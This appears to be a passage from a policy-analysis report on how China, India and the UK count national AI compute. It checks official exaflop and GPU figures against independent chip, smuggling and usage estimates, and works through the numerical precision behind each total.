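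The National Data Administration also describes a national platform for monitoring and dispatch (sending computing jobs to sites with room for them), which may or may not be the same system. According to CGTN, the platform had connected 1.37 million of China's 1.88 million petaflops, or about 72 per cent, by the end of March 2026. The remaining 28 per cent must have been counted some other way, such as through reports from owners or local governments. According to the post on 0dev, connected capacity had reached 1.45 million petaflops by July. If that is correct, the share had fallen to 59 per cent because total capacity grew faster than connected capacity.

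Such a platform may be the most valuable part of the Chinese system for other states, because a government that measures most of its compute automatically could quickly fill in a detailed declaration if it ever agreed to make one. For now, only Chinese officials can see the data, so the platform may make the published total more accurate, but it does not let anyone abroad check that total.

Foreign readers can also misunderstand the few details the ministry releases. Along with the total for June 2026, it published a figure of 71.4 per cent, which Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) translates as the "overall utilization rate" of computing facilities. The Chinese term, 上架率, refers to the share of a data centre's racks that have equipment in them. The figure covers computing facilities of every kind, and it does not measure how much the chips are used,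 since a full rack can hold idle chips. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) finds that use of AI chips varies widely and that facilities led by local governments are a particular concern.

### Do the provinces count in the same unit?

Provinces and cities publish their own totals, usually without stating the numerical precision. If they used the same unit as the national figure, an analyst could see roughly where China's compute is located and add up the local totals to check the national one.

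Shanxi offers the best check, because its figures came out at the same conference as the national 788 exaflops. Huanqiu gives the province 32 exaflops of AI compute and 514,000 of the country's 10.85 million standard racks. Those are 4.1 per cent of the compute and 4.7 per cent of the racks, roughly as expected if both totals used FP16. If Shanxi had counted at FP32, its compute would be about 256 exaflops at FP16, or a third of the national total.

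Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, also seems to report its computing power at FP16. 廉 (2026) reports that the city has more than 125,000 petaflops, 96 per cent of it for AI. The AI portion is about 120 exaflops, or 7.5 per cent of the national total at the end of 2025. If it were measured at FP32, Hohhot alone would have had more AI compute than the ministry had planned for the entire country in 2025.

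The figure for Jiangsu, a rich province north of Shanghai, is less clear. The provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) puts the total at 88.29 exaflops at the end of 2025, of which 65.51 was for AI. The AI portion is 4.1 per cent of the national figure at FP16 but would be about a third at FP32, which is hard to believe when Jiangsu is only one of several provinces with large data centres. FP16 is again the better guess. But the other 23 exaflops are for ordinary computing and supercomputing, which CAICT states at FP32. If Jiangsu's officials followed that convention, their total adds together two different units.

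Local figures therefore give outsiders some geographical detail that the national announcements omit, and analysts can compare them with satellite images of particular cities. Adding them up would be riskier, because they are published on different dates and local officials competing for investors have reasons to overstate them. Hohhot, for example, already calls itself China's "cloud valley" and now wants to become the world's "computing valley". It sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI.

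### The target for 2030

The new plan targets 9,800 exaflops of AI compute by 2030. Unlike the 2023 plan, it has no target for total computing power, which avoids adding ordinary compute at one precision to AI compute at another. The table of targets lists no precision, but its baseline is the 2025 figure of 1,590 exaflops, which is at FP16, so the 2030 target presumably is too.

Going from 1,590 to 9,800 means multiplying AI compute by about six in five years, or growing by 44 per cent a year. China's AI compute has been growing much faster than that, and from September 2026 it needs to grow by only 37 per cent a year to reach the target on time. If China kept adding 407 exaflops every quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, it would reach the target in early 2031, slightly late, so the target requires little more than building at the present pace. A foreign government that treated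 9,800 as the upper limit of China's ambitions could easily be wrong, as it would have been with the 2025 target.

The plan also budgets 3.8 trillion yuan over the five years for information infrastructure, which includes telecoms networks as well as data centres. It calls for clusters of 10,000 AI chips and clusters of 100,000 or more, and for more work on adapting facilities to Chinese-made chips.

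### What the figures leave out

The ministry's quarterly announcements do not list sites or break the total down by owner, so a reader can't tell how much compute belongs to companies such as Alibaba and how much to state telecoms operators or local governments. They also do not indicate whether the total includes computers owned by the armed forces or security services, or servers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

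The omission of chip types matters most for judging what China can train, since a few fast chips and many slow ones can give the same total. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) narrows the possibilities a little by reporting that China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, or at least 520,000 chips between them. If they were all H100s, they would supply about 514 exaflops at dense FP16, or 24 per cent of the total for June 2026. Slower chips would supply a smaller share, unless many of the facilities are well above the minimum size.

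## Testing China's figure against independent chip counts

China's official total for the end of 2025 was 1,590 exaflops, which equals about 1.6 million H100 equivalents if the ministry uses dense FP16 ratings. Two estimates from April 2026 imply that 1.8 to 2.0 million H100 equivalents were physically in the country around then. The size of the official figure is therefore believable, but its growth is harder to explain, because in late 2025 it rose faster than China seems to have obtained chips.

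### Counting chips by source

ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented:

| Source of chips | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | company filings |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | press reports, court cases and a simulation |
| Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | company reports |
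| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | known projects, tender documents and a simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The first three rows cover chips inside China and add up to about 1.82 million H100e. The figure for legal purchases is the most certain, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute, and much of the uncertainty in that row is about how fast its chips are.

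ChinaTalk estimated smuggling with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picked a value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculated the total, and repeated this 200,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. A single news story can also change the estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

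Rented compute is the largest row and the least certain. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on rented chips, because sending data to and from China takes too long. A reader commented on the article that rules against exporting Chinese user data are a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right, because a company can run a whole training job inside one foreign data centre, where the delay to China hardly matters. If the ministry counts only facilities in China, its total leaves out more than a third of the compute that ChinaTalk found.

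### Estimating smuggling from both ends

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates only smuggled chips, with a median of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supply chain and reaches a user in China, so Epoch AI estimates the flow at both points.

At the export end, Epoch AI collected alleged smuggling cases from indictments and investigative journalism. These total nearly 300,000 H100e, of which Supermicro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed account for about 250,000. Epoch AI lowers the total for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have reached China, then raises it for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators have detected a quarter of the smuggling, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The resulting estimate is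 about 530,000 H100e.

Epoch AI makes its estimate at the Chinese end by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, some handling a few dozen chips a month and one handling a single order for 2,000. Including an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer, this method gives about 700,000 H100e. The final estimate combines this figure with the one from the export end, which gets more weight because the export cases include specific quantities.

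Epoch AI's median is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, partly because it counts more chips and assumes that more of them were fast B200s. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both build on a model by CNAS (2025), and ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's data for legal purchases and for Huawei. CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024.

Later evidence on smuggling is mixed. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed and could not find about 50,000 of its chips. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia has since said that it had identified "substantially" all of them, without giving a number, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model already allows for the possibility that none of these chips reached China. But Grunewald also cites a press report that Chinese companies moved about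 240,000 banned chips into the country, in shipments worth $7.5 billion. Some of those chips may be Megaspeed's.

The highest estimate, from SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If these were all H100s, there would be between 770,000 and 1.1 million of them, depending on whether the gigawatts include cooling. If some were newer chips, the total in H100e would be higher. The estimate is from December 2026, so it may include a year of smuggling that the April estimates could not. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data, and outsiders can't check most of it.

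### An estimate from demand

A second ChinaTalk article, by a different author, counts work instead of chips:

- Chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses keep 237,000 H100e running at all times.
- Chips that serve users are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so this work takes 431,000 H100e.
- Training takes another 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000.
- Only a fifth of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, so the whole stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2, or 2.8 million.

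The two authors compared notes only after finishing, and their totals are almost identical. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the last step of one estimate multiplies everything by five, which assumes that 20 per cent of the chips are working. Its author chose that factor from conversations and from values other people had proposed. The stock would be 1.9 million H100e if 30 per cent of the chips are working, and 5.6 million if 10 per cent are.

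The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes chips waiting for users and training clusters idle between runs, and the one-fifth assumption covers some of that idleness again. On average, only about 271,000 H100e are busy, including the 237,000 that serve users and about 34,000 for training (298 million chip-hours spread over a year). If those are a fifth of the stock, the stock is 1.4 million, half the published estimate. The supply count is a better basis for testing the official figure.

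### Does the official total match?

Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI converts the ministry's total into chips, so the comparison here is original arithmetic on their numbers, using the H100's FP16 ratings in teraflops:

1,590 exaflops × 1,000,000 ÷ 989 = 1.61 million H100e (dense)

1,590 exaflops × 1,000,000 ÷ 1,979 = 0.80 million H100e (sparse)

ChinaTalk's count for chips inside China is 1.82 million. Epoch AI describes its 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's total, which implies 2.0 million, though other comparisons in the same report imply slightly over 1.8 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 10 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. Ten per cent of the 20 million H100e that existed worldwide at the end of 2025 would be 2 million.

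With dense ratings, the official total is 10 to 20 per cent below the independent ones. A small shortfall is to be expected, because ChinaTalk counts chips sold by makers, while the ministry apparently counts facilities. Some of the sold chips would still have been in transit or in boxes.

If the ministry used sparse ratings, the official total would be less than half of ChinaTalk's count. It would even be below 1.15 million H100e, the figure obtained by taking the low end of all three of ChinaTalk's ranges for chips inside China. The ministry could still be using sparse ratings if its count misses more than half of the country's chips, so the comparison makes dense ratings more likely but doesn't prove that the ministry used them.

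Hohhot's reported AI compute also hints at the use of dense ratings. The city's 120 exaflops equal about 121,000 H100e with dense ratings and 61,000 with sparse ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus, in Hohhot's territory, has 81,000 H100e, so with sparse ratings one campus would have more compute than the whole city. But the two figures have different dates, and the campus may have grown in between.

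The comparison rules out reading the 1,590 exaflops as an FP32 figure, because that would equal 23.7 million H100e, more than the whole world had. It also suggests that the ministry is unlikely to have invented most of the total.

The ministry could still be counting the wrong chips, because omissions and additions can cancel out in the total. CAICT's 2025 report cites a market estimate that buyers in China received more than 2.7 million accelerators in 2024, about 820,000 of them Chinese. That leaves almost 1.9 million foreign chips in one year, nearly as many as ChinaTalk counts in legal purchases since 2020. The market estimate probably includes many weaker cards that ChinaTalk leaves out. The official total may include them too, along with consumer graphics cards and server chips from before 2020.

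The ministry's count may also leave out some of the smuggled chips. According to Chinese financing documents described by Grunewald, the AI developer Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. Selling such chips is legal inside China, so the owners need not hide them from Beijing, but officials might not think to include a drone distributor when they survey data centres.

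The error ranges are also wide. The high ends of ChinaTalk's three ranges add up to 3.0 million H100e. The official figure could be too high by 40 per cent or too low by almost half and still fall within the ranges.

### Did enough chips arrive to explain the growth?

Between June and December 2025 the official total rose by 802 exaflops, or about 811,000 H100e. The published estimates don't give China's total chip supply for 2025, but they allow a rough calculation:

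- **Legal purchases: 75,000 to 140,000 H100e.** Nvidia sold H20s in China until April 2025. Estimates that ChinaTalk collected for 2024 range from 700,000 H20s to more than a million, which leaves 500,000 to 800,000 for 2025. AMD sold a few more chips.
- **Smuggling: 312,000 to 480,000.** The lower number is ChinaTalk's median and the higher one is Epoch AI's.
- **Chinese makers: 390,000 to 740,000.** This is Huawei's total minus 300,000 to 550,000 chips for 2024, plus anything from none to all of the smaller makers' sales.

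Together these come to between 0.8 and 1.4 million H100e for the year, and the official full-year growth is within that range. The rise from IDC and Inspur's 725 exaflops for 2024 to 1,590 equals about 875,000 H100e.

The timing of the increase is hard to reconcile with the estimated supply. The official total rose by only about 40,000 H100e in the second quarter, then by 811,000 in the second half, when half a year's supply would be 400,000 to 700,000. Legal H20 sales had also stopped by then. Smuggling could account for the difference if the amount smuggled in 2025 was near 1.3 million, the top of Epoch AI's range.

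In the first half of 2026 the official total rose by another 595 exaflops, or about 602,000 H100e. Washington had allowed sales of the H200 from December 2025. According to IFP, Nvidia had made about 250,000 of them by early March, when it paused production to wait for import approvals from Beijing. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. A large increase in Chinese production is also unlikely, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026.

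If Chinese production and smuggling continued at their 2025 pace, China gained between 350,000 and 650,000 H100e in those six months. The official growth is near the top of that range. The 2,592 exaflops that 周 and 赵 reported for September imply that China added 412,000 H100e in the third quarter, while the 2025 pace would have supplied at most about 300,000.

Late installation probably explains much of the jump in 2025. A chip bought in early 2025, or even in 2024, would enter a count of facilities only when the data centre opened or its owner reported it. This fits the pattern in 2025, when total growth matched supply but most of the growth appeared at the end of the year.

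The ministry may also have widened its coverage as it connected more provinces to its monitoring platform. If it had done so all at once, the total would have jumped once and then grown at its earlier pace. Instead, the total has kept growing by about 300 to 400 exaflops a quarter. Wider coverage could explain that growth only if the ministry were still finding facilities a few at a time.

Chips that the April estimates missed would better explain the continued growth, and trade statistics suggest that there were some. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on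 average, a price they think only AI servers reach.

In Epoch AI's data, the $2.5 billion Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e. At that rate, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100e, enough to cover most of the gap between the official growth in 2026 and the other known supply. The true number is probably lower, because smugglers charge a premium and the trade category includes ordinary servers.

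Inflation is also possible, if local officials reported planned chips as installed. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) gives an idea of how much this could add. Strider, an intelligence company, found 207 Chinese AI data centres in public sources up to March 2025:

| Status | Data centres | With known capacity | Capacity (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 106 | 94 | over 350 |
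| Announced | 101 | 74 | over 395 |

If all the announced centres had been added to the official total in the second half of 2025, finished or not, they would account for about half of the rise. There is no public evidence that this happened. But Strider classifies a partly built centre as operational and records its full planned capacity, and a provincial official could easily do the same.

The list is less useful for checking the national total. Its sum of about 750 exaflops is close to the ministry's 748 for March 2025 only by coincidence. More than half of the listed capacity did not exist yet, so the operational centres have less than half the ministry's total. The list also mixes numerical precisions because many sources do not state one. Strider looked for sites that Chinese sources call intelligent computing or supercomputing centres, so it may have missed many that private companies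 run under other names.

Public data cannot show whether growth in China's official total beyond known chip sales comes from inflated reporting or from real chips that the sales data miss. Only real chips would need more electricity, so satellite images and provincial power data would help to tell the two apart.

### How many of the chips are in use?

The 71.4 per cent "utilisation rate" that Xinhua reported for June 2026 measures how many racks were filled, not how many chips were in use. Evidence about the chips suggests that a much smaller share of them was in use, at least in earlier years.

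The Chinese technology site TMTPost estimated that AI centres offered 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of 2024 and that customers used 560 million, or about a third, according to ChinaTalk. The hours offered equal about 390,000 chips running around the clock, which makes the sample large. The average rack rate at the time was just under 60 per cent, so a rate of 71.4 per cent is compatible with most chips standing idle.

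TMTPost's utilisation rates also vary with the type of operator. Public clouds reasonably achieve 40 to 60 per cent and government clouds 25 to 40, while organisations that keep chips for themselves generally use no more than 5 per cent of their capacity. These figures may exaggerate the contrast, because they support the case for moving chips into public clouds, which Alibaba and Huawei were urging on the government.

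Chinese journalists gave several reasons why the chips sat idle. During the boom of 2023, companies and local governments bought chips assuming that owning them would be profitable, often without the expertise to run them. Many developers then gave up training their own models, and user demand had not yet grown enough to occupy the chips this freed. Telecoms operators and local governments also bought Chinese chips that customers found hard to use. Some people in the industry expected the surplus to end by mid-2025.

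Low use seems to have lasted longer, because in November 2025 CAICT raised concerns about centres led by local governments. Some centres are exceptions, such as one in Ningbo that reports over 80 per cent use. In April 2026, CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) still listed difficulty matching supply with demand as a constraint on the industry. Neither report gives a national rate for AI chips.

Even chips that are in use may be unable to work together. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, calls a cluster "fake" if its 10,000 chips are scattered over several data centres, and "pseudo" if they share a building but never train one model together. The official total counts the chips in both kinds of cluster in full. Some of the 52 facilities that China reports as having more than 10,000 chips could be pseudo clusters, which would make them much less useful for training a leading model.

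China could still put its idle chips to use. Some local governments have encouraged cloud companies to rent out their unused capacity. If the share of capacity in use rose from one third to two thirds, China's chips would do twice as much computing, but the ministry's total would not change.

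## India's count of GPUs under the IndiaAI Mission

In March 2026 a minister told India's parliament that the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs. Private cloud companies own the chips and have agreed to rent them out through a government website at fixed prices. Press reports from the same month suggest that the scheme's users were running only about a fifth of them.

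### Private chips on a public portal

The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. According to Hindustan Times, 44 per cent of that was for compute. An early answer to the upper house, Rajya Sabha (2024), gives the goal as "10,000 or more" GPUs. Instead of buying them, the IT ministry invited cloud companies to apply for empanelment, a place on a list of approved suppliers. It works as follows:

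1. Each company quotes an hourly price for every type of chip it can offer.
2. The lowest quote for a type becomes its "L1" rate. The lowest bidder joins the list first, and under the rules in NeGD (2025) any other bidder offering that type can join by matching the price.
3. The companies commit a number of chips. In the first round they had six months to install them.
4. Startups, researchers and public bodies apply for chips through the IndiaAI Compute Portal, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the bill for most uses. For companies developing foundation models (large general-purpose models) it pays the whole cost of the computing, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

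In March 2025 the ministry reported the first results in Rajya Sabha's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). Companies had offered 14,517 GPUs at L1 (lowest-bid) rates, which averaged 115 rupees per GPU per hour. A 40 per cent subsidy lowers that to 69 rupees, close to the 65 that ministers now quote.

The count records commitments, so it can rise even if no chips arrive in India. A senior official told Agrawal (*10 Firms to Provide 14,000 GPUs*, 2025) that the suppliers already had over 10,000 of the first 14,000 or so GPUs. The scheme therefore reached its original goal largely by listing existing chips.

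The owners can also have other customers. In October 2026 an official told Business Standard that Indian demand was too low, and that the government would probably encourage suppliers to sell computing time to anyone in the world at commercial rates (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). In the latest round of bidding, which covers 10,000 more GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of use from the winning bidders and distribute it to applicants. Those chips would be closer to a state holding than the earlier ones, though companies would still own them.

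### The published series

| Date | GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10,000 | goal |
| March 2025 | 14,517 | offered at L1 rates |
| May 2025 | 34,333 | approved in two rounds |
| July 2025 | 34,381 | "onboarded" |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | "onboarded" |
| Mid-2026 | 62,000 | press report |
| End of 2026 | 100,000 | target |
| No date | 200,000 | goal, including private investment |

The May 2025 total comes from the government's Press Information Bureau, whose *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) adds 15,916 new GPUs to the 18,417 from the first round. Ministers gave parliament the next two totals, which appear in The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* and IANS's *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026).

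The published GPU count becomes unclear after that. In February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised 20,000 more GPUs "in the coming weeks", according to PIB's *India’s AI Moment* (2026). A trade report, *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, later put the addition at 24,000 and the total at 62,000, but qualified both figures with "reportedly".

Official sources have not confirmed the increase. The news agency ANI covered two further answers to parliament, one in July (*IndiaAI Mission*, 2026) and one in August (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026). Both stories give the number of suppliers, by then 15, but no total for GPUs. Outlook Respawn's *India GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026) found just over 38,000 GPUs on the portal in July. A ministry web page last updated in November, Digital India's *IndiaAI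 Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, still gives "more than 38 thousand". The 38,231 from March therefore seems to be the latest exact official figure, and the 62,000 is best treated as announced capacity. The ministry was still seeking bids for 10,000 GPUs in October.

Outlook Respawn reports a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, which would require the official count to more than double within weeks. The 200,000 figure seems to have begun as a forecast of demand. *MeitY’s Abhishek Singh* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that a senior ministry official said in March that India might need up to that many as AI use spread. The trade report describes the figure as a goal for a public-private partnership, so it probably covers more than the portal.

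### Onboarded, installed and used

Officials and journalists describe the same 38,000 GPUs differently. Ministers call them "onboarded", Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* calls them "empanelled", and another PIB document calls them "deployed". Only "deployed" suggests that the machines are working.

In June 2025 about 17,300 GPUs were in place, half the 34,333 that the government had approved. Outlook Business takes the 17,300 figure from press coverage of a meeting between IndiaAI, the agency that runs the mission, and its suppliers. The government had announced the second round less than three weeks earlier, so a large gap between approved and installed GPUs was normal.

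Progress differed widely between companies. Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* reports that Yotta, the largest supplier, had installed nearly half its GPUs and was waiting for the rest. Jio was still buying its GPUs, and CtrlS had shown purchase orders but had not confirmed any installation. E2E Networks told Inc42 that all of its roughly 1,256 GPUs were running (*Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*).

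By early 2026 the bigger problem was finding users. The blog veda.ng relays figures that the Economic Times took from a letter IndiaAI sent to its suppliers:

| Stage | GPUs | Share of committed |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by suppliers | 33,099 | 100% |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% |
| In use | 7,418 | 22% |

These numbers are third-hand, but TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also reported in March that users were running only a fifth of the portal's GPUs. It attributes the low use to slow installation, slow allocation and customers' lack of money. The letter's total for committed chips is about 5,000 below the total given to parliament that month, and nobody seems to have explained the difference.

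A few model developers may account for most of the use. Sarvam, a startup building large language models, received 4,096 H100s from Yotta in 2025. If it still had and was using all of them when IndiaAI wrote the letter, it accounted for more than half of the 7,418. Chips that nobody uses through the portal aren't necessarily idle, since their owners may have rented them to someone else.

Members of parliament were asking about the gap as early as February 2025. Rajya Sabha's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025) includes a question about the delivery schedule for the 10,000 GPUs and details of their use. The 2026 answers that ANI covered report use in GPU-hours, with 9.318 million approved for 237 projects. The 38,231 chips could supply that many hours in about ten days if they all ran non-stop.

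The approved GPU-hours cannot cover everything the scheme pays for. The portal's public list of users, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, shows total subsidies of 13.26 billion rupees. Dividing that by the approved hours gives about 1,420 rupees per GPU-hour, more than three times the full price of the most expensive chip on PIB's 2025 price list. The hours probably exclude the large model developers, or count a server with eight chips as one unit. Either way, they are a poor measure of how much the chips are used.

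Cobrapost's *Affordablity Is Key To AI Success In India* (2026) reports an even lower figure for working chips, from Rajan Anandan of the venture capital firm Peak XV. He said that India had fewer than 10,000 "active" GPUs at the end of 2025, and that the number had since grown tenfold. His starting figure conflicts with the 17,300 installed by June 2025 unless "active" means in use, in which case it fits the letter well. Tenfold growth would mean up to 100,000 active GPUs by autumn 2026, far more than the portal lists, but he may have been counting private data centres too.

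### Which chips are they?

A count of GPUs gives little idea of computing power without a list of the GPU models. The table below shows what the computing power would be if all 38,231 chips were the same model, based on Nvidia's dense FP16 ratings.

| If every chip were | Teraflops per chip | Total (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| L4, a small card for running models | 121 | 4.6 |
| A100, released in 2020 | 312 | 11.9 |
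| H100 | 989 | 37.8 |
| B200 | about 2,500 | about 96 |

The same GPU count could therefore represent 5 exaflops or almost 100. The portal offers very different chips. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, a guide with prices from March 2026, suggests the L4 for jobs such as detecting signatures, at 45 rupees an hour. A B200 costs 323 rupees an hour. A group of eight H100s, which the guide recommends for training models with 70 to 100 billion parameters, costs 1,224 rupees an hour.

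Unlike China's ministry, IndiaAI publishes a breakdown. An undated table on the portal lists each of 14 suppliers and how many chips of each model it has committed:

| Chip | Number |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16,496 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8,192 |
| Nvidia H200 | 7,916 |
| Google Trillium | 5,548 |
| Nvidia L40S and L4 | 3,581 |
| AMD MI300X and MI325X | 1,224 |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1,200 |
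| Nvidia A100 | 676 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 and 3 | 248 |
| Total | 45,081 |

The total is 6,850 higher than the figure given to parliament, but most of the difference seems to come from what counts as a GPU. Trillium is a tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's own type of AI chip, and PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) lists 1,050 TPUs separately from the 38,000 GPUs. Without Google's and Amazon's chips, the table adds up to 38,333, within about 100 of the minister's figure.

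The 38,231 chips could supply roughly 47 exaflops at FP16, equivalent to about 48,000 H100s (H100e). The H100s and H200s count as 24,412 H100e and the B200s as about 20,500. The A100s add about 200 and the remaining Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips about 2,800, using their makers' ratings. The total is above the 38 exaflops or so that 38,231 H100s could supply because the B200s are faster than H100s.

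Yotta supplies all the B200s, so over 40 per cent of the compute depends on one company installing one type of chip. The table doesn't show how many of them are running. If the 7,418 chips in use in early 2026 were all H100s, they would provide only about 7 exaflops.

For a foreign analyst, the table may be more useful than the headline count. It lists the chips' owners, and Construction World reports that the data centres are in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar. The portal's list of users gives the type of chip and the supplier. An outsider can ask a named company whether it has installed its chips, as Indian journalists did in 2025, and compare its reply with what ministers tell parliament. China publishes its total more regularly, every quarter, but without comparable details that an outsider could ask about.

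### Compute outside the scheme

The count covers only chips that companies have committed to the portal, and private plans are already much larger. Yotta alone plans 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*. In August 2026 Free Press Journal's *Indian Firm AM Intelligence Places Order For 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin System* reported a binding order for a data centre in Hyderabad, with delivery due in early 2027. Google is also building a $15 billion site in Visakhapatnam and Amazon an $8.3 billion one in Maharashtra, according to PIB. These plans don't show how many AI chips now run outside the scheme.

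Data centre power capacity gives only a loose upper limit on the number of AI chips in India. PIB puts the capacity of India's cloud data centres at about 1,280 MW in early 2026. If the 38,231 GPUs were all H100s, they would need about 53 MW of IT power, or 74 MW with cooling and other losses, around 5 per cent of the national capacity. Much of the rest probably runs ordinary servers for banks, shops and government offices, so the total doesn't imply that India has twenty times as many AI chips as the portal lists.

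The government's own machines are also missing from the count, but they are much smaller. The National Supercomputing Mission, a separate programme for research institutions, had 40 machines with a combined 68 petaflops in September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). If that figure is at FP64, about 2,000 H100s would match it. The government has also ordered an AI system of about 1.1 exaflops for a state data centre in Delhi. At dense FP16 that would equal about 1,100 H100s, but the August answer, as ANI reported it, does not include the numerical precision.

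## The UK's AI Research Resource and its 2030 target

The UK's main compute figure covers a few government-funded machines. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) started as two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and ministers have promised to expand it from 21 "AI exaflops" in 2025 to 420 by 2030. Isambard-AI's chip count yields 21 exaflops only if each chip is counted at Nvidia's highest 8-bit rating. At that rating, the 2030 target equals about 106,000 H100e. In July 2026, officials still listed only the original two machines as the current resource.

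### Two machines and their users

DSIT, then the science and technology ministry, and UKRI, the state's research funding agency, describe the hardware in their official guide, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2025). The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each combining an H100-type GPU with an ordinary processor. The University of Cambridge, in partnership with Intel and Dell, runs Dawn, which has 1,024 Intel GPUs.

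Academics, public researchers and small companies can apply for free computing time. A first-time user can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours and a small company up to 20,000, to use within three months. Even the larger award is only enough to run about nine chips continuously over that period, so it suits experiments and small models. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, each have a guaranteed share of the computing time.

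The UK government's national contact point also added the programme to an international database of AI policies in April 2026. The entry, OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), lists both machines and the promised expansion. This is close to a declaration to other states, though the database exists to compare policies, not hardware.

### What is an "AI exaflop"?

In January 2025 the government promised to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. The baseline was unclear because most of Isambard-AI had not yet opened, so the promise could have referred to a much smaller capacity. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published in July, clarified that the baseline was 21 AI exaflops and the 2030 target was 420.

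The roadmap has a box explaining AI exaflops. According to the box, a billion people with calculators would need 665 years to match one second of the AIRR's work. The box omits the precision of the calculations and whether the rating is dense or sparse. The GPU in a GH200 has the same peak speeds as an H100, so the chip count can supply the answer:

| Rating | Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips (exaflops) | H100e behind a target of 420 |
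|---|---|---|
| FP16 dense | 5.4 | 425,000 |
| FP16 sparse or FP8 dense | 10.8 | 212,000 |
| FP8 sparse | 21.6 | 106,000 |

Only the last row fits. Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity* confirms that the 21 exaflops is 8-bit performance and puts the 64-bit figure at a little over 250 petaflops, about 84 times lower. The sparse rating follows from the arithmetic, and it means the chips would skip half the sums in the calculator example.

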